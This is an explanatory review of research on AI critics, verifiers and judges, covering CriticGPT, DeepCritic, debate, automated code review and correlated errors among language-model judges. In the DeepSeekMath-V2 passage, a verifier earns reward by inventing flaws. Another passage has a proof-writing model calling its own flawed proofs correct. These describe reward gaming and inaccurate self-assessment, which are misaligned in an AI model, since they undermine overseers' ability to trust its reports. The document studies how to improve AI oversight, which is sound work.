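Readers might have accepted bad criticisms because they saw so many on the screen. To check for this, some writers put a deliberate, well-hidden flaw in their summaries and recorded what it was. Readers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The writers judged 73% of the unaided criticisms valid and 71% of the aided ones, so the help did not make readers much less careful. However, most of the extra flaws readers found with help were minor, and people's own critiques were more helpful than the model's.

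Saunders and colleagues also trained the model to answer yes or no when asked whether a summary had any flaw. It was better at this than at describing the flaw, and the gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. They suggest that models have relevant knowledge that they can't or don't put into words. Another possible explanation is that a model may learn that summaries of long passages usually leave something out, and so correctly answer "yes" without finding an omission. In either case, a person who gets only a "yes" still has to search for the flaw.

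### How OpenAI built CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, described CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code. They built it in five steps:

1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote and inserts a subtle bug, then describes the bug as a reviewer would. In one example, a function should create several separate lists. After the edit it creates several references to a single list, so changing one changes them all. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
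2. The contractor ranks four critiques of the altered code without knowing their source. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth is the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor also rates whether each critique catches the bug, leaves out other serious problems, complains about trivia or invents a problem.
3. A reward model learns to predict these rankings.
4. Further training adjusts the critic so that its critiques get higher scores from the reward model.
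5. When the critic is in use, a search program has it write many critiques of the same code and picks one.

The search makes the critic quote a piece of the code and comment on it. It tries this four ways, keeps the two best critiques so far, and extends each of them in four more ways. After four rounds it has 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates. It then picks the one with the highest value of

*R* + *λn*,

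where *R* is the reward model's score, *n* is the number of quoted passages, and *λ* is a number that the operator chooses. A higher *λ* favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs and also contain more invented ones. The operator can change this balance without retraining the critic.

The planted bugs give the raters something definite to look for. Raters agreed with one another less when they compared critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on such code did much worse. (GPT-4 rather than people judged that last comparison.)

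### CriticGPT and human reviewers

The human reviewers were contractors who produced training data for ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, the language of the code, and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than they did. Raters preferred its critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on bugs ChatGPT had made itself.

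In one case, a critic model caught a bug in a function that should open files only in a folder called "/safedir". The code checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir", so it would also have opened files in a folder called "/safedir2". A reviewer can easily miss this bug because the check looks like exactly what the task asked for.

ChatGPT with no special training as a critic also caught many more planted bugs than the contractors, so much of the advantage came from the underlying model. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poor results mainly to short reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They accept that some people could surely outperform the models.

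In another test, contractors edited critiques drafted by CriticGPT, often deleting comments and seldom adding any. The edited critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and more complete than those contractors wrote alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than the critiques contractors wrote alone.

The training reduced false alarms, but they remained common. Critics in the study that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones. A catch rate therefore means little by itself, since a critic that flagged every line would catch every bug.

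McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training set that a first rater had marked as flawless, most of which did not involve code. A person then reviewed the answers it flagged, with the critique in view, and in 24% of cases found a flaw that substantially lowered the rating. When a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. The figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and the critique may have swayed the rater. Even so, a critic that can point to hundreds of overlooked errors is useful for cleaning data.

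A critic could also make the data worse. If every rater sees suggestions from the same critic, its bias becomes a systematic error in the ratings, and collecting more ratings will not cancel it. McAleese and colleagues raise this possibility. They did not train a new model on the corrected ratings, so the experiment does not show whether the better reviews would lead to a better chatbot. The experiment also used short, single pieces of code, whereas a bug in a real project may depend on several files.

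### Critics that reason before a verdict

When language models review mathematics, they often repeat a solution's reasoning and then approve it. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a small critic to examine each step more thoroughly. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, first wrote a critique of each step, then a second critique that had to test the step by another method or look for mistakes in the first critique. The team kept a solution only if the final verdict on every step agreed with a human label. Of the 4,100 faulty steps in the material they kept, the first critique had approved 565, and the second had corrected those verdicts.

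The team first trained the small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate about 4,500 of these double critiques. They then trained it on new solutions, rewarding it for identifying the first wrong step or for approving a solution that had none. People had labelled some of these solutions. For the rest, the team cut each solution off after every step and had another model finish it several times. If most attempts succeed from step three but none do from step four onward, step four probably contains the mistake.

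Yang and colleagues measured each critic's accuracy separately on wrong solutions, where it had to name the first bad step, and on correct ones. They combined the two rates, *a* and *b*, as 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). A critic that approves everything scores zero, and one with rates of 50% and 90% scores about 64%.

| Critic | Average score on six sets of problems |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 34.1 |
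| After imitating the double critiques | 54.1 |
| After practice with automatic labels | 63.5 |
| After practice with human labels | 67.1 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4 |

The model in the last row had learned to write long reasoning before answering, but had no training as a critic. A mathematics model of the same size that had not learned to reason at length scored 20.0. Learning to reason therefore seems to improve criticism, although the two models may differ in other ways.

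The trained critic also helped a model ten times its size. Qwen2.5-72B solved 77.0% of a set of 500 mathematics problems by itself, and 82.0% after revising its solutions in response to the critic. Critiques from the untrained 7B model lowered its score slightly, to 76.2%. Critiques from the reasoning model in the last row of the table raised it to 83.4%, partly because that model often ignored an instruction to stop at the first error and wrote out the right answer, which Qwen2.5-72B could then copy. Zhou and colleagues' verifiers had also tended to solve the problem themselves.

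### Rewarding a critique for the revision it produces

A critique can be accurate without helping anyone fix the work. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) therefore rewarded critics according to whether their critiques led to better answers. The generator wrote five revisions in response to each critique, and a judge compared each revision with the original answer twice, once in each order. Each comparison scored 1 if the judge preferred the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the judge preferred the original. The critique's reward was the average of the ten scores, and training made critiques with high rewards more likely.

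One of their critics started from Llama 2 7B, an older model from Meta. Before training, its critiques led to revisions that scored an average of 70.8 out of 100, no better than the 72.6 that generators achieved by revising their answers without a critic. Training the critic on the results of revision raised the score to 81.1, but training it on which critiques a judge liked best raised it only to 72.3, so a critique that reads well evidently does not always help.

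GPT-4 judged the revisions in this test, so some of the gain could reflect its bias toward certain writing styles. Yu and colleagues also report more accurate revisions on questions with answer keys, which that bias can't explain. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports results on programming-contest problems, where tests decide whether a program is correct. A model guided by a trained critic solved 11.76% of the problems after one round of criticism and revision and 15.15% after three. Revision made a correct program incorrect in only 0.85% of cases.

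### Checking the criticism

Yang and colleagues illustrate their critic's thoroughness with a problem about four consecutive even numbers, starting with *x*, whose sum is a perfect square, *y*². One step in the solution is that *y* − 2 and *y* + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The untrained model approves this step. The trained critic rejects it after a long argument that *y* only has to be even. Yang and colleagues present this as a success.

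But the claim is true. The sum is 4*x* + 12, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 8 because *x* is even. So *y* must be twice an odd number, and *y* − 2 and *y* + 2 are both divisible by 4. For example, 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36 = 6², and 4 and 8 are both divisible by 4. The critic left out the condition that *x* is even. A strict marker could still object that the solution doesn't prove its claim, but the critic did not raise that objection.

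In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain how training can encourage invented objections. Their verifier reads a proof, lists its flaws and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first they rewarded it only for matching an expert's score. Suppose an expert gives a proof 0 because its ninth step is wrong. A verifier that invents a flaw in the third step and also gives 0 gets the full reward, so this reward doesn't teach it to find the real error.

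They therefore trained a second checker to read the proof together with the verifier's list of flaws, and to rate whether those flaws exist and justify the score. Experts had rated a set of such lists to train it. The verifier's reward became

(1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*,

where *s*′ is the verifier's score, *s* is the expert's score and *m* is the second checker's rating, from 0 to 1. (The reward also required the right format.) In the example, *s*′ equals *s*, but *m* is 0, so the verifier gets nothing.

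The average rating of the verifier's lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The rise may overstate the real improvement, because the second checker gave those ratings and the verifier was trained to get high ratings from it. The design is still sensible, since confirming a reported flaw is easier than searching a whole proof for one.

Later in the project, the two checkers replaced human markers. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the second checker voted on whether each reported flaw was genuine. A confirmed flaw lowered the proof's label, while a proof with no confirmed flaw got the label "correct". Repetition works well for flaws that are hard to spot. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of catching a flaw, all 64 attempts will miss it only about once in 850 cases. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, 64 attempts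 are no better than one, and the proof enters the next round of training with the wrong label.

Shao and colleagues tested the complete system on 24 problems from three recent competitions, with experts marking the final proofs. The system revised its proofs until one passed all 64 checks or it reached a limit. The experts accepted 20 proofs in full, all of which had passed every check. On the other problems, the model had usually identified real faults in its own proof. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. These problems have precise statements and established standards of proof, so the result doesn't show that a similar critic would do as well on a business plan.

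The project also suggests that a checker needs training in checking but doesn't have to be a separate program. When the proof-writing model had to prove a theorem and assess its proof in one reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The team then rewarded it for honest self-assessment as well as for good proofs, and in the final tests a single model both wrote and checked the proofs.

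### Debate

A critic's claims normally go unchallenged, but in *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between them. Each model can win by exposing the other's mistakes, and the judge has to settle only the points they disagree on.

The best-known experiments use multiple-choice questions about short science-fiction stories that the judge has not read. If the question is whether a ship's captain knew about a leak, one debater can quote the line in which he reads the engineer's report, and the other then has to explain that line away. According to McAleese and colleagues, such experiments showed that debate can help people answer more accurately. They also cite work by Khan and colleagues (2024), in which judges tended to be more accurate when the debaters were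 more persuasive. The opposite result was possible, since a more persuasive model might also have been better at defending a false answer.

The stories suit debate unusually well because the judge lacks information rather than skill, and a short quotation can supply that information. McAleese and colleagues call this a toy setting. It doesn't show whether debate helps a judge who has the whole text of a difficult proof but can't follow it. Debate could in principle help such a judge if the argument narrows to a single step that the judge can assess. It can't help when both debaters accept the same false statement, because neither will challenge it.

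McAleese and colleagues think that debate may be much more effective than a single critique, but they did not compare the two.

### Automated code review in 2025 and 2026

Programmers now use critics routinely in code review, the inspection of a proposed change before it joins the main program. OpenAI's reviewer is a descendant of CriticGPT that can read the whole project and run its code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that these abilities let it catch more serious bugs with fewer false alarms than a model that sees only the change. They deliberately let it miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a positive expected value, which they write as

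*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*,

where *p* is the chance that the comment is right, *S* is what a correct comment saves, *V* is the cost of checking it and *F* is the extra damage from a false alarm. Suppose checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm costs another 10. A comment about a bug that would take an hour to fix later is worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. A comment about a misspelling that saves 5 minutes is never worth making, because even a correct one only breaks even.

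Anthropic sells a competing reviewer, which uses several AI agents to look for bugs and tries to verify each one before reporting it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of the company's code changes with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company began using the tool. In one case, the reviewer flagged a one-line change that would have stopped users from logging in to a service, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have noticed the problem.

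Outside researchers have studied public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examines 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) studies code changes that AI agents wrote. It also cites an earlier large analysis of how often programmers act on comments.

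| Who measured | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues, on OpenAI's own tool and staff | Comments that led the author to change the code | 52.7% |
| Anthropic, on its own tool and staff | Findings that engineers marked as incorrect | Under 1% |
| Cynthia and colleagues, on public projects | Comments in discussions that someone marked as resolved | 71% |
| The analysis that Chowdhury and colleagues cite | AI comments that programmers addressed | 0.9% to 19.2%, against 60% for human comments |

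The figures differ so much partly because they measure different things. A programmer can mark a discussion as resolved after rejecting the comment, so 71% probably overstates the share of useful comments. Anthropic's figure counts only mistakes that an engineer marked, so it misses bad comments that engineers ignored. OpenAI's figure is the clearest of the four because it requires a change to the code. The remaining 47.3% are not all false alarms, since an author may agree with a comment but decide that the fix isn't worth the effort. Both companies were also assessing products they sell.

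*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 AI code review tools on more than 22,000 comments and found that their effectiveness varied widely. Comments more often led to changes when they were short and included code, or when a programmer had asked for the review.

Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. The most common explanations were that the suggestion was wrong or that the programmer had written the code that way on purpose. A critic given only the code can't always distinguish a mistake from a deliberate choice. The sample is small and may be unusual, since programmers had replied to only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments.

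Chowdhury and colleagues found that projects accepted 45.2% of the changes that only automated tools had reviewed, and 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. They conclude that AI reviewers should not replace people. They may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence, because programmers may not bother to review a change they expect to reject. That would produce the same gap however good the tool was. The automated reviewers also included security scanners, not just chatbot-style critics.

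None of these figures measures how many bugs the critics missed. That would require a complete list of the bugs in the code, which nobody has for a working project. Trębacz and colleagues came closest by testing their reviewer on bugs that people had already confirmed. It found a large share of the serious ones, but consistently fewer in code written by OpenAI's own model than in code written by people. The confirmed bugs came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments, so the test left out any bug that the earlier reviewer had missed. Planted bugs, like those in the CriticGPT study, give a true catch rate, but only for the kinds of bug that people think to plant.

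Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee. Their reviewer makes no comments on 64% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent writes entirely on its own. Some of those changes have no bugs, and others have bugs that the reviewer missed or left out to avoid a false alarm, but the programmer sees the same empty review either way.

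## When the checker makes the same mistakes

A checker catches an error only if it doesn't make the same mistake as the generator. Suppose a generator is wrong 10% of the time. If the checker misses one in ten of the wrong answers, undetected errors make up 1% of all answers. If it misses half, they make up 5%. Experiments on ordinary software and on language models show that programs built separately often fail on the same inputs, so using a second model as a checker usually removes fewer errors than one would expect from its accuracy.

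### Two checkers with the same accuracy

A checker's average accuracy doesn't show how many errors it will miss. The table compares two checkers on 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct.

| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct answers rejected, out of 900 | 90 | 50 |
| Accuracy of the verdicts | 90% | 90% |
| Undetected errors, as a share of all answers | 1% | 5% |

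A program that accepted everything would also be 90% accurate. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a different measure, *verifier gain*, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share of all answers that are correct. The gain is 8.8 percentage points for checker A, 4.4 for checker B, and zero for the program that accepts everything.

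An accuracy figure can also mislead when it was measured on the wrong mistakes. Developers may test a checker on planted errors or on another model's answers, and the result may not carry over to the model it will check. Zhou and colleagues found that a checker can miss far more of a strong generator's mistakes than of a weak one's.

*Correlation* measures how far two programs' errors coincide. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the programs are wrong on exactly the same questions. If each program is wrong with probability *e* and the correlation is *ρ*, both are wrong with probability

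*e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*).

With *e* at 10%, a correlation of 0.44 raises this from 1% to 5%.

Two programs' errors can coincide even if the programs are unconnected. Suppose 20% of the questions are hard, and each program gets half of the hard ones wrong and none of the rest. Each is then wrong 10% of the time. But both are wrong on a quarter of the hard questions, which is 5% of all questions.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

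Engineers relied on errors being independent long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, and a system runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them produce. The Airbus A310 airliner ran two versions of the program that controlled its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program read simulated radar data and determined whether to launch an interceptor. Each had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, then ran on a million more. A 28th program, which had already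 gone through several million tests, supplied the correct results.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If their failures were independent, we would expect two or more programs to fail together on about 126 of the million tests, given their individual failure rates. Two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

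One pair shows what this means for checking. A program from the University of California at Irvine failed 936 tests. A program from the University of Virginia failed only 0.23% of all tests, so by chance it should have failed about two of those 936. It failed 325 of them. A checker that was right 99.8% of the time overall would have been wrong on a third of the cases where the other program needed it. (Knight and Leveson counted a joint failure even if the two wrong outputs differed, so a comparison of outputs could still have caught some of these.)

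Many of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, but a computer's rounding can make the results differ. More than one programmer forgot a case when testing whether three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson had debugged the specification beforehand and did not think it caused these faults. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

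Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Their experiment used one fairly small program, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degree programs. Supporters of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, added that experiments cannot establish independence for systems that must almost never fail. For example, observing a failure that occurs once in a billion hours would take more than 100,000 years of testing on a single computer.

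### Shared mistakes among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in more than 350 models. When two models both answered a question wrongly on one set of four-option questions, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

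Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A plausible wrong option can lead many models to the same error, and a mistake in the answer key makes every model that answers correctly appear to share an error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested the answer-key explanation with 15 small models that made rough estimates of quantities. The models erred on the same questions in the same direction, and removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed their shared error by only 5.3%. Plausible wrong options are harder to rule out as an explanation, but a checker that chooses the same wrong option as the generator will still accept the generator's answer.

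Many verifiers solve the question themselves and compare answers, so it matters whether they reach the same wrong answer as the generator. Suppose such a verifier is wrong on 70% of the questions that the generator gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. It will then accept 42% of the generator's wrong answers. When the two wrong answers differ, the verifier correctly rejects the generator's answer, but does so by comparing it with another wrong answer.

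Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. On the four-option questions, coming from the same company raised this agreement by about two percentage points, while a typical increase in either model's accuracy raised it by more than five. When some models were used to grade others, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted the mistakes they shared. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected correct answers to questions it got wrong.

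#### A measure of similarity

Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore built a measure that subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

*κ* = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>).

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the rate expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. If both models are right 80% of the time on four-option questions, they should both be right on 64% and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, *κ* is about 0.42. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version uses the probability each model gives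 to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as fairly similar.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version of the test, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

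They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. *κ* was higher in the more accurate groups, and harder questions explained little of the trend. The evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show why capable models make similar mistakes, or whether the trend holds for essays or computer programs.

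#### Stronger judges in 2026

Newer models fit the trend. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two replies in 400 cases with known answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the formula above, two judges with that correlation that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong about 4.8% of the time. If one is wrong, the chance that the other is wrong rises from 8% to about 60%.

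By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 check AI agents' work against lists of requirements, and found that their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on programming tasks. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, the comparable figure for Hossain and colleagues' judges is about 42%. The three models interpreted the requirements differently, and GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions in programming tasks as compulsory. Their errors still may not be independent, since the errors of two judges that are each wrong 20% of the time would overlap by 11% through chance alone.

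### A model checking its own answers

The generator's and checker's errors should be most correlated when a model checks its own output. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models became less accurate when they tried to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, as Song (2026) recounts in *When Does a Second Model Help?* Stechly and colleagues got mostly similar results when they tested GPT-4.

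A model may fail to correct a mistake because it lacks the knowledge, or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by putting the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. One example was the claim that one plus one is three. The models often corrected the user's version and continued past their own. Tsui defines the *blind spot* as

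1 − (rate of recovery from its own mistake) / (rate of recovery from the user's).

Across 14 models without reasoning training, the rate of recovery from mistakes was on average 64.5% lower when the mistakes were in the model's own replies than when the same mistakes were in users' messages. With that average drop, a model that recovered from 80% of the mistakes in users' messages would recover from only about 28% of them in its own replies.

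Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge they needed. Tsui attributes the problem to post-training examples, which seldom show anyone noticing and correcting an error. Most examples in the ordinary training sets contain no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while a typical example contains 30 of them in one set written by reasoning models and 170 in another.

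Presenting a model's mistakes to it as someone else's helps less than tests with planted mistakes suggest, because many planted mistakes are ones the model wouldn't have made. When Tsui tried this with errors that models had made naturally, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

Reasoning models do much of their checking within the first answer. Lu and colleagues searched the working of 21 models for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. These phrases show that a model tends to check its work, but not that its checks succeed. A second round of self-checking added almost nothing for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, which makes sense because an error that survived the first check is likely to be one the model has trouble detecting.

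Lu and colleagues also compared models before and after reasoning training. The training made the models more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but better at checking answers from other model families. Shao and colleagues trained a single model to write and check proofs, and showed that training aimed at self-assessment can do more to help a model check its own work.

### Preference for its own writing

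A judge could also favour its own output because of the style. Song cites work by Panickssery and colleagues (2024) that found language models do this. However, a strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are good, so researchers need a separate measure of quality.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes studies that used tasks with verifiable answers, where a judge is justified in giving a high mark to a correct answer from its own model family. Essays and conversations have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared each judge's ratings of them with those of three other models, treated as "gold" judges. This removes some of the effect of response quality, but the gold judges may also be biased, and stronger ones might have given better measurements.

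*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing a judge's votes for its own wrong answers with its votes for the wrong answers of a similarly capable model. Suppose a judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one 40% of the time, and the other model's wrong answer 35% of the time. Only the five-point difference is evidence of self-preference. The other 35 points come from the judge's difficulty with the questions.

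A judge's apparent preference for its own work can disappear once a study controls for quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw preference for its own selections, but nearly every other judge rated those selections highly too. After the study accounted for quality and for two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad, no significant self-preference remained. *Who Judges Matters* reports that other studies adjusted for quality and still found that judges favour models from their own family. The size of the bias therefore seems to depend on the judge and the task.

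### Which changes help

#### A different model family or different training data

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. A verifier from a different model family than the generator improved the results more than one from the same family, and much more than the generator did when it checked its own answers. The more the two models' solutions resembled each other, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. The gains were largest for mathematics, sudoku and logic puzzles, and smaller for factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

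But a verifier from a different company can still make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average error correlation of about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Hossain and colleagues found a clear family effect on one set of questions and none on another. These results are compatible with Lu's. A verifier from another family avoids a model's bias toward solutions like its own, but it still has trouble with questions that are hard for most models.

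In Song's experiment, reviewers looked for 150 planted errors in code and documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from its being a different model. Song worked alone and could not verify all the records of Claude's reviews.

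There is less evidence on training data, because companies rarely publish their data and their models differ in many other ways. Changing only the random starting point of training is not enough to make two models' errors independent. Two of Hossain and colleagues' judges differed only in that starting point, and their errors were more strongly correlated than those of different models usually were.

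#### Tools and outside information

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer that sees only the code has nothing to compare it with, and such a reviewer may accept a program that does the wrong thing consistently. Tests and sources can supply the missing evidence, but only if they are independent of the agent that wrote the code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that coding agents trusted tests they had written themselves, and that these tests barely reduced the chance of missing an error. An agent that misunderstands a request can write the same misunderstanding into both the program and its test. No model in that study was a reliable reviewer, as lenient ones accepted most of the wrong code and strict ones rejected about half of the correct code.

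#### Hidden authorship

Removing an author's name is easy and worth doing, since *Self- and Other-Labels* reports that such labels bias judges in both directions. But it can't remove a misconception that the judge and author share. Goel and colleagues' judges favoured models similar to themselves, even when those models came from other companies. Starting a new conversation may not help much either. Song found that Claude's reviews scored 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in a fresh one, a difference small enough to be chance.

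#### Panels of judges

A panel takes a vote among several judges. Kohli notes that Verga and colleagues (2024) found panels of smaller models better than a single large judge. Kohli's own panel of nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, in 1,000 cases labelled by 100 people. The nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones, by the formula for correlated labels. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

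Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been unanimously wrong in about 0.02% of such cases. People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings, but the panel was equivalent to only two independent judges on questions with fixed answers too. Weighting the judges by accuracy barely helped. Choosing the best judge in advance is difficult because it requires an answer key.

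Hossain and colleagues compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of replies:

| Panel | Average accuracy of its judges | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six strong models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

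The small models rarely made the same errors as the strong ones, so adding them made the panel more independent. But they also made many more errors, and the mixed panel was less accurate than the three best judges. On a set of safety questions, where the strong models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel scored highest, at 71.3%. Adding more independent judges therefore helps only if they are accurate enough.

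A vote also can't remove a bias that all the judges share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), language models' ratings of how wordy a text was followed its length much more closely than people's ratings did.

Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples before relying on a panel. A developer can do the same for a single checker by having people mark a sample of the generator's real answers, then counting how many of the wrong ones the checker accepts. With 100 wrong answers, a measured false pass rate of 50% is accurate to within about ten percentage points. If the generator is wrong 10% of the time, people need to mark about 1,000 answers to find 100 wrong ones.

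## Selecting answers and training models by a checker's verdicts

Developers can have a model keep trying until an answer passes a check, or train it to write more answers like those that pass. Even an imperfect checker can improve a model this way. But repeated selection also keeps wrong answers that the checker accepts, and training can teach the model to produce more of them.

### Trying again until an answer passes

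In *resampling*, the generator writes one answer after another until the checker accepts one. The GPT-4 puzzle experiments used a program that never accepted a wrong answer, so extra attempts could only help. Rejecting a correct answer does little harm because the generator can try again, whereas accepting a wrong one ends the search.

On a given task, the probability that a passing answer is correct depends on how often attempts are correct, how often the checker passes correct answers, and how often it passes incorrect ones. More attempts make it more likely that some answer will pass, but an answer that passes on the hundredth attempt is no more likely to be correct than one that passes on the first.

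Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. Each task comes with a limited number of tests, and other researchers later wrote much more thorough ones. The study used the original tests as the checker and the thorough tests to judge whether a program was correct. One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

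The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. For many models, a passing program was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so even unlimited attempts would not have let them match its accuracy.

A simple model in the paper's appendix shows how the limit arises. It uses values measured for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. On the easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, each attempt is correct 87% of the time. On the hard ones, it is correct 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of the wrong ones. For 1,000 tasks, these values give the following results:

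| Attempts allowed | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Nothing accepted | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 559 | 110 | 331 | 449 |
| 2 | 644 | 172 | 184 | 472 |
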